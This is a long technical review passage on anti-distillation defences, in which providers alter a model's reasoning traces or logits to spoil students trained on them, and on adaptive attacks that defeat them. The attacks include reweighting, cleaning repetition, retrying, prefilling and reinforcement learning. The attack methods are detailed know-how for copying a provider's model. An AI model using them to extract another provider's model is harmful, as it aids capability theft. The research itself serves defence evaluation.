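Savani and colleagues presented antidistillation sampling at NeurIPS 2025. The method estimates whether training on one more token of the teacher's text would make the proxy better or worse at a task.

To measure this, the provider computes the proxy's loss, ℓ, on held-out reasoning traces for the task. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the proxy gives to the traces, so a lower loss means a better student. The provider chooses which skill to protect by choosing the traces.

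Let θ stand for the proxy's weights and p(w; θ) for the probability it gives to the token w after the text so far. Training on w moves the weights a small step in the direction that raises log p(w; θ) fastest:

θ⁺ = θ + η ∇log p(w; θ)

Here η is the step size, and the symbol ∇ denotes a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives how fast a quantity rises as that weight increases. The step changes the proxy's loss by

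Δ(w) = ℓ(θ⁺) − ℓ(θ)

If Δ(w) is positive, training on w makes the proxy worse. A provider could compute Δ(w) for every token and favour tokens with high values. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would have to compute 100,000 gradients and evaluate the loss on the whole set of traces 100,000 times before choosing each token.

Most of this work is avoidable. For a very small step, the change in the loss is proportional to the step size, and

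Δ(w)/η → ∇ℓ(θ) · ∇log p(w; θ) as η → 0

The dot denotes an inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds the results. The inner product is positive when the changes that make w more likely also raise the loss. The first gradient, ∇ℓ(θ), doesn't depend on w or on the text so far, so the provider can compute it once and store it, but the second gradient differs for every token.

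The last simplification uses the symmetry of the inner product. The same number also gives the rate at which log p(w; θ) changes when the weights move in the direction that raises the loss. The provider can therefore move the weights in that direction and see which tokens become more likely, without training on any token. With g for the stored gradient and ε for a small number, the estimate is

Δ̂(w) = [log p(w; θ + εg) − log p(w; θ − εg)] / 2ε

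The weights θ + εg give a slightly worse copy of the proxy, and θ − εg give a slightly better one. Running each copy once gives the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, so only two runs are needed. The published algorithm uses the unchanged proxy instead of the better copy and also needs two runs.

Savani and colleagues set ε to 0.01. The models compute with 16-bit numbers, so if ε is much smaller, rounding errors are much larger than the difference being measured, and if it is much larger, the change in log p(w; θ) is no longer proportional to ε. Computing the inner product directly gave similar results, but sampling took about eight times as long because the direct calculation ruled out a standard way of speeding up the model.

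### The sampling rule

With P for the teacher's original distribution, the released distribution is

Q(w) = exp(log P(w)/τ + λ Δ̂(w)) / Z

The first term favours tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability, where τ is the usual temperature. The second favours tokens to which the worsened proxy assigns a higher probability than the improved proxy does. The control strength λ sets the balance between the two terms, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. At λ = 0, the rule is ordinary temperature sampling. The rule is a tilt with penalty −Δ̂(w), so it penalises tokens that would help the proxy.

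The table works through one step with invented numbers, ε = 0.01, τ = 1 and λ = 0.5.

| Token | Teacher | Worsened proxy | Improved proxy | Δ̂ | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | 0.70 | 0.500 | 0.510 | −0.99 | 0.46 |
| Now | 0.20 | 0.300 | 0.297 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Hmm | 0.10 | 0.200 | 0.193 | 1.78 | 0.26 |

The average Δ̂ over tokens from the original teacher is −0.41, so training on them would lower the proxy's loss. Under the released distribution, the average is 0.15, so training on its tokens would raise the loss, although "So" is still the most likely token.

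Useful values of λ are much smaller than 0.5 in practice. Savani and colleagues' teacher model scored 82% on a set of school mathematics problems at λ = 0.0025, 71% at 0.0036 and 28% at 0.0065. Strongly altered traces also contain stray words and long repetitions.

The derivation covers one training step on one token, starting from the proxy's original weights, but a real student takes many steps on thousands of traces, and its gradients change as it learns. The rule also doesn't account for how a token affects the rest of the answer. Experiments are needed to test whether these approximations are good enough.

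Savani and colleagues contrast their method with fixed distortions, which an attacker can learn to invert. They compare it to a stream cipher, which encrypts each piece of a message with a new piece of a key. But unless the provider changes the proxy or the stored gradient, the same preceding text always produces the same adjustment, so the method depends on keeping both secret. An attacker who had the two proxy copies and the full released distribution could subtract λΔ̂(w) from each log probability and recover the teacher's original distribution. An attacker who saw only the generated text would first have to estimate the released distribution by sampling.

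### Tests on a student from another family

The teacher in the main tests was a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning from its own R1 model. The proxy was Qwen2.5 3B. The student was Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, which is from a different model family, so the tests covered the realistic case in which the provider guesses the student wrong.

Savani and colleagues used three benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MATH (harder mathematics problems), and MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects). They computed the gradient g from 30% of each benchmark's training questions. The teacher wrote reasoning traces for the other 70%, and the student trained on those traces for four passes.

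Any change that makes traces noisier might harm a student trained on them, so antidistillation sampling was compared with raising the teacher's temperature. On MMLU, the teacher scored 72%, and a student trained on its ordinary answers scored up to 52%. Raising the temperature until the teacher's score fell four points left the student at about 52%. When antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's score by the same amount, the student's score fell to 40%.

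On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the student's accuracy from 65% to 56% while lowering the teacher's from 90% to 89%. Raising the temperature enough to cause the same loss in the teacher's accuracy didn't harm the student at all. To make the student worse than it had been before distillation, a provider using temperature had to reduce the teacher's accuracy to 20%, while a provider using antidistillation sampling could keep it at 70%. The score before distillation was measured by giving the untrained student a few worked examples in its prompt. On MATH, antidistillation sampling also reduced the student's accuracy with relatively little loss in the teacher's.

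In another comparison, Savani and colleagues shuffled the adjustments among the tokens and flipped their signs at random. This preserved the size of the adjustments but destroyed their connection to the gradient. They concluded that the original adjustments contain useful information about what harms a student.

During training, the student's loss on the altered traces fell while its loss on held-out traces rose. The student was learning to imitate the altered traces, and this made it worse at the task.

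These tests favoured the provider by letting it compute the gradient on questions from the same benchmark later used to test the student. A real provider would have to guess which of many skills the attacker wanted. The tests also didn't cover coding and tool use, the skills attackers mostly want. Savani and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept.

### Mixing the teacher with the proxy

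Allouah and colleagues use a method that takes less computation and needs neither the gradient nor the set-aside traces. It uses the geometric mixture described earlier, Q(w) ∝ P(w)^(1−λ) S(w)^λ, with S as the proxy's distribution. They call it a product of experts, Geoffrey Hinton's name for models that multiply several distributions together. Generating each token requires running the teacher and the proxy once each.

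The rule is based on the assumption that a student learns most from tokens to which the teacher gives a higher probability than the proxy does, but it doesn't measure whether training on a token would help or harm the student. Suppose the teacher gives the correct next number in a calculation a probability of 0.90 and a wrong number 0.10, while the proxy gives them 0.30 and 0.70. With a proxy weight of 0.65, the released probability of the correct number falls to 0.55. Mixing in the weaker proxy's probabilities can therefore cause the teacher to make mistakes it would otherwise have avoided.

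When the proxy is competent, the mixture may solve a problem by a different method. One problem was to find a value of an unknown function from an equation. The teacher alone first worked out the function's general form, while the mixture substituted two well-chosen numbers and got the answer immediately.

Allouah and colleagues compared the rule with antidistillation sampling, using the same teacher, proxy and student models as Savani and colleagues. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over three runs.

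| Problems | Method | Teacher | Passive student |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87 | 57 |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 |
| GSM8K | Product of experts | 82 | 39 |
| MATH | None | 62 | 15 |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 |
| MATH | Product of experts | 60 | 9 |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the student's score more than the product of experts did, for about the same drop in the teacher's score. The MATH results don't show which method works better, because the standard error of the student's score with the product of experts was almost three points and the student learned little even from the unaltered teacher.

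### Retraining the teacher's last layer

In *DOGe*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) build the change into the teacher's weights by retraining only the final matrix, which turns the model's hidden state into logits. The provider doesn't have to run a proxy while serving users, and can switch between an ordinary final layer and a defensive one.

Training minimises the quantity

L − λ × (average KL divergence of the teacher from the proxies)

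where L is the usual loss on good answers, which the teacher wrote itself before the change. The second part rewards the teacher for giving high probability to tokens that the proxies consider unlikely. It applies only to the reasoning, and a mask removes it from the final answer. The teacher therefore learns to reason in ways that the proxies find hard to predict while still reaching the right result. In a typical altered trace, it adds expressions of doubt and repeats checks that it has already made.

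Product of experts moves the teacher's distribution towards the proxy's, and DOGe moves it away, yet both made students worse. The distance between teacher and student therefore doesn't by itself determine how much the student learns. Product of experts removes good steps that the proxy wouldn't have taken, while DOGe adds hard-to-predict steps of little value.

Li and colleagues present a theorem that students will do worse, but their tests are stronger evidence, because the theorem assumes something close to its conclusion. They assume that their proxies represent the students an attacker might use, and that text far from the proxies' predictions is hard for those students to learn from. But text from a much better teacher would also be far from the proxies' predictions, and it could be excellent training material.

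Li and colleagues used two teachers, the 7-billion-parameter model that Savani and colleagues used and the newer Qwen3 8B. Each had a single Qwen proxy in the main tests. Li and colleagues trained the final layer for only 100 steps on GSM8K, then tested two students with about a billion parameters each. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for the 7-billion-parameter teacher. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge.

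| Model | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | +1.5 | +0.8 | −2.4 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, student | −12.9 | −20.8 | −18.9 | −9.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B, student | −22.7 | −20.4 | −31.7 | −39.0 |

With Qwen3 8B as the teacher, the Llama student lost between 8.4 and 17.8 points and the Gemma student between 15.2 and 23.1. Both students lost accuracy on science and everyday knowledge even though the defensive training used only mathematics. This matters to a provider that can't predict which skill an attacker wants.

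It's hard to say how much of the loss DOGe caused, because Li and colleagues define the comparison student in two ways. In one place it is a student distilled from the unaltered teacher, which is the right comparison, and in another it is the student before any distillation. If the figures use the second definition, some of the loss could come from fine-tuning itself, which can damage a small model even when the training text is good.

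The method is also sensitive to the control strength. At a third of the default value, 0.00003, it gave only modest protection. At about three times the default, teacher and student accuracy both fell to nearly zero. KL divergence has no upper limit, so a strong enough reward for increasing it can outweigh the need to keep the teacher useful.

### Altering the logits that a student copies

The methods so far try to protect the text of an answer. In *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who trains a student to match the teacher's full distribution at every token. The attacker runs the teacher on correct answers to a set of questions and records the teacher's logits at every position. The student must use the same tokens as the teacher so that their logits correspond. Most services now return far less than the full distribution,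 so the defence is mainly relevant to providers that still offer it.

The provider multiplies the teacher's logits by a learned matrix before releasing them. A full matrix for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have ten billion entries. Fang and colleagues instead start from the matrix that leaves the logits unchanged and add a correction built from two thin matrices, each with 32 numbers per token. The correction adds only about 0.1% to the model's parameters.

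Fang and colleagues train the matrix to keep the correct next token likely while misleading a proxy student. They compute the directions in which the original and altered logits would move the proxy's weights, and train the matrix to widen the angle between them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the angle rose from zero to about 101 degrees. Because this is over 90 degrees, the proxy's step goes slightly against the one it would have taken with the original logits.

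Fang and colleagues justify the method with conditional mutual information, which here measures how much information the logits carry about the preceding text beyond what the correct next token carries. If it were zero, as when the logits point only to the correct token, the student would gain nothing by matching them. The researchers prove that multiplying the logits by a matrix can't increase this quantity. But an invertible matrix leaves it unchanged, and a matrix of this form is almost always invertible. The protection then comes from making the information harder for a student to use, not from removing it. The researchers also acknowledge that they haven't proved that pushing the directions apart reduces the information.

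Because a reversible matrix is a fixed change of the kind described earlier, an attacker with enough pairs of original and altered logits could estimate the matrix and undo it. The same applies in principle to DOGe's new final layer if the service reveals full logits.

The table shows the scores, in percent, of Qwen2.5 students trained with the standard method of matching distributions. The students always trained on the correct answers as well, and the first column of results shows their scores from training on those answers alone.

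| Task | Student | Correct answers only | With original logits | With altered logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3B | 68.4 | 73.1 | 71.7 |
| GSM8K | 1.5B | 58.8 | 62.9 | 58.5 |
| MMLU | 3B | 59.9 | 60.5 | 58.9 |
| MMLU | 1.5B | 52.6 | 55.3 | 54.0 |
| MATH | 3B | 49.4 | 50.8 | 44.0 |
| MATH | 1.5B | 31.8 | 33.2 | 29.4 |

The teacher's own accuracy on MATH fell from 53.8% to 50.4%. The largest loss among these students was 12 points on GSM8K, when the 1.5B student was trained on the altered logits with AlphaNet, another way of matching distributions. Effects on MMLU were smaller. Fang and colleagues suggest that errors build up over the long solutions in mathematics, while most MMLU questions need only a choice between options.

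Students in the table scored at most 4.7 points higher with the original logits than with the correct answers alone, so the provider could deny them only a small benefit. In four of the six rows, the student scored lower with the altered logits than with no logits. An attacker who noticed this could ignore the altered logits and train on the correct answers.

Fang and colleagues didn't test that response. Neither Savani and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested students that filtered, reweighted or repaired the teacher's output. But Allouah and colleagues trained adaptive students, which recovered much of the accuracy that passive students had lost.

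### When the proxy differs from the real student

All four methods rely on estimating what would happen to a student the provider has never seen. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, criticise antidistillation sampling and DOGe for this, because a provider often doesn't know which model the attacker has or how the attacker trains it.

For antidistillation sampling, a short calculation shows what has to carry over from one model to the other. When λ is small, the tilt changes the average effect of a token on the real student by about

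λ × Cov(Δ̂ for the proxy, Δ for the student)

Cov is the covariance over tokens drawn from the teacher's original distribution. It is positive if tokens that harm the proxy also tend to harm the student. If it is zero, the provider makes its answers worse and gains nothing. If it is negative, the altered answers teach the student better than the original ones.

The next table continues the example with "So", "Now" and "Hmm", using the same original and released probabilities. Of the two invented students, one responds to the three tokens somewhat as the proxy does, and the other responds differently. A negative average means training lowers the student's loss.

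| Model | Effect of So, Now, Hmm | Average before the tilt | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | −0.99, 0.50, 1.78 | −0.41 | 0.15 |
| Similar student | −0.9, −0.3, 0.2 | −0.67 | −0.44 |
| Dissimilar student | −0.5, −1.0, −0.8 | −0.63 | −0.72 |

The similar student still learns from the altered text, but more slowly. The dissimilar one learns faster than before.

In the published tests, the harm mostly carried over from the proxy to the student. Answers altered using a Qwen proxy damaged a Llama student, and Savani and colleagues got broadly similar results when the teacher and student came from one family, either Qwen or Llama. Hartman and colleagues repeated the method on two Llama students and one from Google's Gemma family, and again found that a provider has to give up some teacher accuracy to lower the student's. Models from different companies may respond alike because they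 learn from much of the same public text. However, all of these students had only one to three billion parameters, and a rival laboratory would probably train a much larger one.

Fang and colleagues measured most directly how much the effect weakens when the student differs from the proxy, because they also attacked with the proxies themselves. On GSM8K, the altered logits lowered the proxies' scores by an average of 8.8 points and other students' scores by 4.5. On MATH, the drops were closer, at 6.6 and 5.6 points. The other students came from the same families as the proxies and included the untuned versions of the same models, so these figures don't show how the method would work on a very different student.

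The attacker's training method mattered too. The Qwen proxy lost only 1.5 points on GSM8K with standard matching but more than 13 with each of the other three methods. This is odd, because the provider had trained its matrix against standard matching. Evidently, the provider's knowledge of the student's exact weights and training method did not guarantee a strong effect.

A poor proxy can also reduce the teacher's accuracy. When Allouah and colleagues replaced their 3-billion-parameter proxy with a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family and kept antidistillation sampling's control strength at 0.052, the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 82% to 21%. Lowering the strength to 0.027 restored it to 82% but weakened the defence, as the passive student then scored 40%, up from 34% with the larger proxy. The product of experts was less sensitive to the smaller proxy. At an unchanged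 weight, the teacher's accuracy fell from 82% to 78% and the student's rose from 39% to 45%.

A provider has to tune the control strength for each combination of teacher, proxy and task, rather than copy a setting from someone else's tests. In Hartman and colleagues' experiments, a strength of 0.08 lowered the teacher's MATH score by less than one point but reduced its GSM8K accuracy from 89% to 39%. The provider can measure the effect on real students only by training some.

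Using several proxies might make a defence less dependent on any one of them. Li and colleagues compared Qwen3 4B alone with Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 1.7B together, and the Llama student's accuracy differed by less than one point on every benchmark. They concluded that one proxy is enough. But both proxies come from the same family, so adding the second gives the provider little information about students from other families. A more varied set is harder to build because all these methods compare the teacher and proxy token by token, and models from different families usually divide text into different tokens.

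## Do hard-to-learn answers still protect a model when the attacker adapts?

Hard-to-learn answers mostly don't protect a model against an attacker who adapts, at the strengths a provider could use without ruining its own answers. In 2026, three research groups tested antidistillation sampling, which favours tokens expected to harm a student model, against attackers who do more than train on the answers as received. In most of these tests, the students regained much of the accuracy they had lost to the defence. There is one clear exception, and nearly all the evidence comes from small models doing mathematics.

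### Giving useful examples more weight

Allouah and colleagues describe the contest as a game with two moves. The provider moves first and chooses a released distribution Q whose KL divergence from the original distribution P stays within a budget ε. The attacker then decides which released answers to concentrate on. This produces an effective training distribution R, whose KL divergence from Q has to stay within a second budget, ρ. Each answer y has a value v(y), which measures how much training on it would help the student. The provider wants the average value under R to be low and the attacker wants it to be high, so the outcome is

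min over Q of max over R of E_R[v]

The attacker can drop answers or give some more weight, but can't train on answers the provider never released. When ρ = 0, the student is passive.

The attacker's best reply is the provider's tilt with the sign reversed:

R(y) ∝ Q(y) exp(η v(y))

Here η sets how selective the student is. If the provider released Q(y) ∝ P(y) exp(−λ v(y)), substituting it gives

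R(y) ∝ P(y) exp((η − λ) v(y))

When η equals λ, the two tilts cancel and the student trains on the teacher's original distribution. In practice they don't cancel exactly, because the defender and the attacker estimate v with different models and the attacker often has only one answer per question to reweight.

Selective students also change which defence is better. Suppose one defence gives every answer a value of 1, and a second gives 90% of answers a value of 0 and the rest a value of 5. A passive student gets an average of 1 from the first defence and 0.5 from the second, so the second is stronger against that student. A student with η = 1 still gets 1 from the first but 4.7 from the second, because it puts 94% of its weight on the answers worth 5. A provider that expects such a student should minimise the logarithm of the average of exp(η v), which counts the most useful answers most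 heavily. The defences that Allouah and colleagues tested use the ordinary tilt, which is the best choice against a passive student.

To estimate the value of a reasoning trace, the attacker computes the student's loss ℓ on held-out examples and works out whether training on the trace would lower it:

v(y) = −∇ℓ(θ) · ∇log p(y; θ)

Antidistillation sampling estimates the same quantity for each token, with the opposite sign. The provider has to use a proxy for the student, while the attacker uses the actual student and recomputes the values throughout training. Within each small batch, the attacker weights every trace in proportion to exp(0.5 v), so a clean solution gets more weight than a trace that breaks down into "raiding raiding raiding". The attacker needs some trustworthy examples to compute the loss but no further access to the teacher.

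The table gives the students' average accuracy, in percent, over three runs.

| Problems | Defence | Passive student | Adaptive student |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 57 | 57 |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 34 | 52 |
| GSM8K | Product of experts | 39 | 49 |
| MATH | None | 15 | 15 |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 9 | 13 |
| MATH | Product of experts | 9 | 13 |

On GSM8K, reweighting recovered about three quarters of the accuracy lost to antidistillation sampling and a little over half of that lost to the product of experts. It helps because the defences damage some traces much more than others. It isn't just a better way to train, since it made almost no difference to students trained on unaltered traces. Antidistillation sampling looked stronger than the product of experts against passive students, but the two are too close to rank against adaptive ones.

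Deleting suspect traces recovered less accuracy than reweighting did. In another GSM8K test, Allouah and colleagues removed every trace that contained characters from an unexpected script or repeated a token more than eight times in a row. This raised the passive student's accuracy by 2.6 points under antidistillation sampling and 5.5 points under the product of experts. The reweighting student, trained on all the traces, scored 15.7 and 12.7 points higher than the student trained on the filtered traces. Reweighting also worked when the provider used a smaller proxy. With the teacher's accuracy at 82% under antidistillation sampling and 78% under the product of experts, the reweighting students scored 52% and 53%.

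Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, tested a different filter. The attacker discards the fifth of the traces that are hardest for the untrained student to predict. Against antidistillation sampling, this changed the student's GSM8K accuracy by less than three points at every strength of the defence, and slightly lowered it at the mildest setting. The filter had more effect against their own defence, a small trained addition to the teacher's final layer. At that defence's strongest setting, where the teacher's accuracy was 65%, filtering raised the student's accuracy from 34% to 45%.

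### Cleaning the text and asking again

Libon and colleagues argue that nobody can judge whether a defence works without first specifying what the attacker can do. They describe an attacker by a query budget Q (the number of calls to the teacher), a data budget D (the number of different questions available), and an interface profile (what the service lets users send and what it returns). Computation on the attacker's own machines doesn't count against either budget, because the provider has no control over it.

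Most earlier tests assumed that the attacker asks each question once, so Q equals D. But the two budgets have different limits, because good questions take effort to write, while extra calls cost money and increase the risk of detection. An attacker with 5,000 questions might easily afford 10,000 calls.

The experiments used the same teacher, proxy and student as the original tests of antidistillation sampling, with 5,231 questions from GSM8K. They focused on sampling strengths at which the teacher still answered at least 70% of questions correctly. At the stronger settings in this range, a passive student performed worse than if it had never trained on the teacher's traces.

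The first attack only deletes repetition. A short program collapses runs of five or more identical characters, removes duplicate lines and reduces repeated phrases of up to six tokens to a single copy. It needs no extra calls and no knowledge of the defence. At every strength in this range, the student trained on the cleaned traces was more accurate than before distillation, so the traces that had seemed worthless were still useful.

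Libon and colleagues also compared more elaborate ways of cleaning the traces. The best method removed repetition and also deleted tokens that GPT-4o mini picked out as meaningless. With this cleaning, the student lost only about as much accuracy as the teacher did. GPT-4o mini could delete tokens but not write any, so the student wasn't learning from a second teacher. Discarding traces with wrong answers helped only slightly, and deleting tokens to which the student had assigned low probability made things worse, perhaps because some of them carried useful reasoning.

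The attacker can also repeat a question when the answer is wrong. With only as many calls as questions (Q = D), this gained almost nothing, since each retry used up a call that could have gone to a new question. With twice as many calls as questions and up to two retries for each question, the student trained at the three mildest strengths almost matched one trained on ordinary temperature sampling. Stronger settings needed more calls. At the most extreme settings, retrying made little difference because the teacher rarely gave a usable answer.

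### How many retries is it fair to assume?

Libon and colleagues propose deriving the attacker's budget from the defence's effect on honest users. A defence that makes the teacher less accurate forces anyone who needs a correct answer to ask more often. An attacker using the same service can do the same, so a fair test should allow at least as many calls per question as an honest user would need. They call this the matched-utility budget:

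Q = D × (average number of attempts needed for a correct answer)

If every question had a 70% chance of a correct answer on each attempt, getting a correct answer would take an average of 1/0.7, or 1.43, attempts. But questions differ in difficulty, and the hard ones raise the average. If half the questions had a 90% chance and the other half 50%, overall accuracy would still be 70%, but the average would rise to 1.56 attempts. A stronger defence therefore gives the attacker a larger budget. Under this rule, the student almost fully recovered at the stronger settings in the range.

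The argument depends on honest users knowing when to retry. The simulated attacker could check each answer against GSM8K's answer key, but most people don't know the answers to their questions and may accept a wrong one, in which case they would make fewer calls than the formula gives. But Libon and colleagues left out questions that the teacher failed to answer correctly in 16 attempts, up to a tenth of the total, so their figure is too low for a user who retries until the answer is right. The rule is still better than assuming one call per question, which is convenient but has no other justification.

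### Choosing the first word

An attacker who can prefill answers can weaken the defence further. Libon and colleagues started every answer with the word "First" and left everything else unchanged. This added about five points to the student's accuracy, on top of the gains from cleaning and retrying. With the larger query budgets, the student recovered almost fully throughout the range in which the teacher remained useful.

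The effect arises because a tilt changes the top token more easily when the distribution is flat than when it is peaked. Suppose the tilt multiplies the second most likely token's odds against the top one by e. If their probabilities are 0.45 and 0.35, the second token overtakes the first. If they are 0.95 and 0.03, the first remains far ahead. Antidistillation sampling therefore does most of its damage where the teacher's distribution is flat, including at the start of an answer. Once the answer begins with "First", the distribution over what follows is more peaked, so the defence changes the top token less often.

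Removing prefill may not be enough, because users might also be able to make a teacher's distribution more peaked by lowering the temperature or building up a conversation over several turns. Libon and colleagues did not test either method.

### Adding reinforcement learning after distillation

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a serious rival would keep training after distillation. A defence that works only until the next stage of training is therefore of little use against such a rival. In the paper's experiments, distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave better results than either method alone. For example, Llama 3.2 3B averaged 20% on three sets of mathematics problems after distillation, 24% after reinforcement learning and 31% after both.

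To test this, they distilled a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher into a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They used antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. They then trained each student with reinforcement learning on the same questions, rewarding correct answers. The table shows average accuracy in percent across GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva Math. The last column shows accuracy on Minerva Math alone, which is harder than GSM8K.

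| Traces used for distillation | Average before reinforcement learning | Average after | Minerva Math after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 40.3 | 36.9 |
| Unaltered | 38.0 | 40.6 | 39.4 |
| Altered, teacher down 10% | 34.9 | 40.8 | 39.3 |
| Altered, teacher down 30% | 30.7 | 41.3 | 39.2 |
| Altered, teacher down 86% | 13.1 | 34.3 | 31.4 |

Reinforcement learning closed the gaps at the two lower strengths. The student trained on the 30% traces had been more than seven points behind the one trained on unaltered traces, and afterwards it was level. At the highest strength, the gap narrowed from 25 points to 6. That student also ended up below the one that had skipped distillation, so the attacker would have done better without the traces. But the provider's model lost 86% of its accuracy at that strength, so no provider could sell it.

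The averages are weaker evidence than they look, because the defence had almost no benefit to remove. Reinforcement learning without distillation brought the student to 40.3%, and distillation on unaltered traces raised its final score by only 0.3 points. Minerva Math is more informative, because unaltered traces added 2.5 points there, and both sets of mildly altered traces gave nearly all of that gain.

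A second experiment, by Javaheri and colleagues, had a different result. It used Llama 3.2 3B as the student and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher. After distillation, the student averaged 18.5% with unaltered traces, 17.1% when the teacher had lost 10% of its accuracy to the defence, and 14.0% when it had lost 30%. Reinforcement learning raised these scores to 27.9%, 22.3% and 21.4%, which widened the gap between the unaltered traces and each altered set. With either altered set, the student also scored lower than with reinforcement learning alone, which reached 24.3%.

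Javaheri and colleagues suggest that these students may simply have had a worse teacher. Even if so, the attacker still got less from the traces. They also argue that losing 10% of the teacher's accuracy is already too much for a real service, and milder settings didn't harm the student even before reinforcement learning. This is a better argument against using the defence, but it concerns how much accuracy the teacher must lose for the defence to work. For antidistillation sampling, the paper's title claims more than these two experiments support.

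### Why a poor student can catch up

The usual explanation relies on pass@k, the probability that a model gets a question right at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, pass@k shows which questions the model can solve at all, even if only rarely.

Suppose a student has a one in 10,000 chance of solving a problem, and reinforcement learning lets it make eight attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.08%, so there is almost never a correct answer to reward. If distillation raises the chance per attempt to 5%, eight attempts include a success about a third of the time, and reinforcement learning can then make success more likely. An ordinary test would show little progress after distillation, because accuracy on the problem is still only 5%. But the student's pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeds, has risen from about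 1% to over 99%.

The two methods have these effects because they penalise different mistakes. Distillation heavily penalises the student for giving a very low probability to something the teacher wrote, so the student spreads its probability over many approaches, including some that it carries out badly. Reinforcement learning rewards any correct answer and doesn't require the student to use every approach, so the student concentrates on the ones that work for it. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation raised pass@k for large k more than reinforcement learning did, but raised accuracy less.

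Altered traces can fit this account if they still contain workable methods among the stray words and repetition. The student learns both, and reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever leads to correct answers. Traces from a teacher that has lost most of its ability contain few workable methods, which would explain why the highest strength did lasting damage. However, Javaheri and colleagues measured pass@k on students trained with unaltered traces, so extending the account to altered traces is an inference.

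Other research supports the general pattern, with exceptions. In one experiment in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), fine-tuning greatly increased pass@32, and reinforcement learning afterwards raised accuracy but slightly lowered pass@32. When reinforcement learning was applied to the same partly trained model without prior fine-tuning, both measures rose, so distillation isn't the only way to widen the range of problems a model can solve. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that fine-tuning before reinforcement learning helps only under some conditions and can do harm, and that a better score after fine-tuning doesn't necessarily make a model a better starting point for reinforcement learning. A test that ends with distillation can therefore overestimate a defence, as it did with the small Qwen student, or underestimate it,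 as it did with Llama.

### How far the results carry

All three groups attacked antidistillation sampling. Allouah and colleagues also attacked the product of experts, and Javaheri and colleagues attacked services that show only a summary of the reasoning. None of the students in these attacks had more than three billion parameters. Frontier laboratories train far larger models, which might learn from damaged text more easily or might have less to gain from it. The groups also tested their attacks separately. An attacker could combine them by cleaning the traces, retrying the failures, reweighting what is left and then using reinforcement learning, which could have a larger effect than any published attack.

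Mathematics is easier to attack in one respect, because a program can check the answers, and both retrying and reinforcement learning depend on such checks. Code can often be checked too, by running tests, so the results probably apply to coding to some extent. They apply less to advice or essays, where the attacker has no easy way to recognise a good answer. Reweighting could still work there, since it needs only a set of good examples.

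Some evidence comes from outside mathematics. *JudgeStealer* (2026) describes an attack that copies a model's ability to grade other models' answers. The researchers defended the grader much as DOGe does, by retraining its final layer. With Qwen3 1.7B, the defence lowered accuracy by at most 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. One likely reason for the small effect is that grades are short.

Newer defences try to leave less damaged text for an attacker to clean up. Hartman and colleagues limit how visible their changes are, because attackers can filter out or replace obviously damaged traces, and they tested their method on general knowledge as well as mathematics. But Libon and colleagues count this method among the defences that researchers have tried only against student models that train on the text as received.

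Ngo and Chattopadhyay tested an adaptive attacker in *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026). Their method changes the teacher's internal activations so that its reasoning takes on an unhelpful style, such as heavy jargon, irrelevant digressions or false starts, which varies from request to request. On GSM8K, this lowered the accuracy of three of the four student models by roughly 9% to 11%. Paraphrasing the reasoning traces with DIPPER, an older program, didn't restore the accuracy, because it changed the wording but left the digressions in place. The traces became easy to learn from again when Qwen2.5 14B rewrote them with instructions to keep every fact and remove everything irrelevant.

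A model that can clean up the teacher's reasoning may also be able to solve the problems itself, so some of the student's recovered performance could come from the rewriter rather than the teacher. An attacker who already has such a model gains less from stealing a teacher of similar ability. The harder case for the provider is a rewriter that couldn't have produced the reasoning but can still recognise which parts matter.

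### What a defender can still claim

Ngo and Chattopadhyay claim only that their defence raises the attacker's costs, and the evidence supports that kind of claim. The increase depends on the scale of the attack. Doubling the number of calls is trivial with 5,231 school mathematics problems. For a campaign like the one Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, it would mean another 151 million exchanges, with more accounts to buy and more chances of being caught. Deleting repetition costs practically nothing at any scale, while rewriting every trace with a language model adds a modest expense. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing power, but a serious rival would probably pay for it anyway, so it shouldn't be counted as a cost the defence imposes.

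Altered traces also give a defender some protection against careless attackers. An attacker who trains on the traces without cleaning them may end up with a worse model than before, and may discover this only after paying for the data and the training. Careful attackers can avoid most of that loss by first training a small student model on a sample of the traces.

A provider can alter outputs much more strongly if it does so only for suspected distillers, since other customers never see the altered outputs. In tests by Javaheri and colleagues, only the strongest setting had an effect on the small Qwen student that survived reinforcement learning. But attackers would soon notice a teacher that gets most questions wrong, and they could move to a new account. The provider would also have to catch nearly all of the attacker's traffic. When Ngo and Chattopadhyay altered only some of the training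 traces, the harm to the student became pronounced at 75%. With half or fewer altered, the student did about as well as with no defence.

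## Is it better to withhold or rewrite the reasoning?

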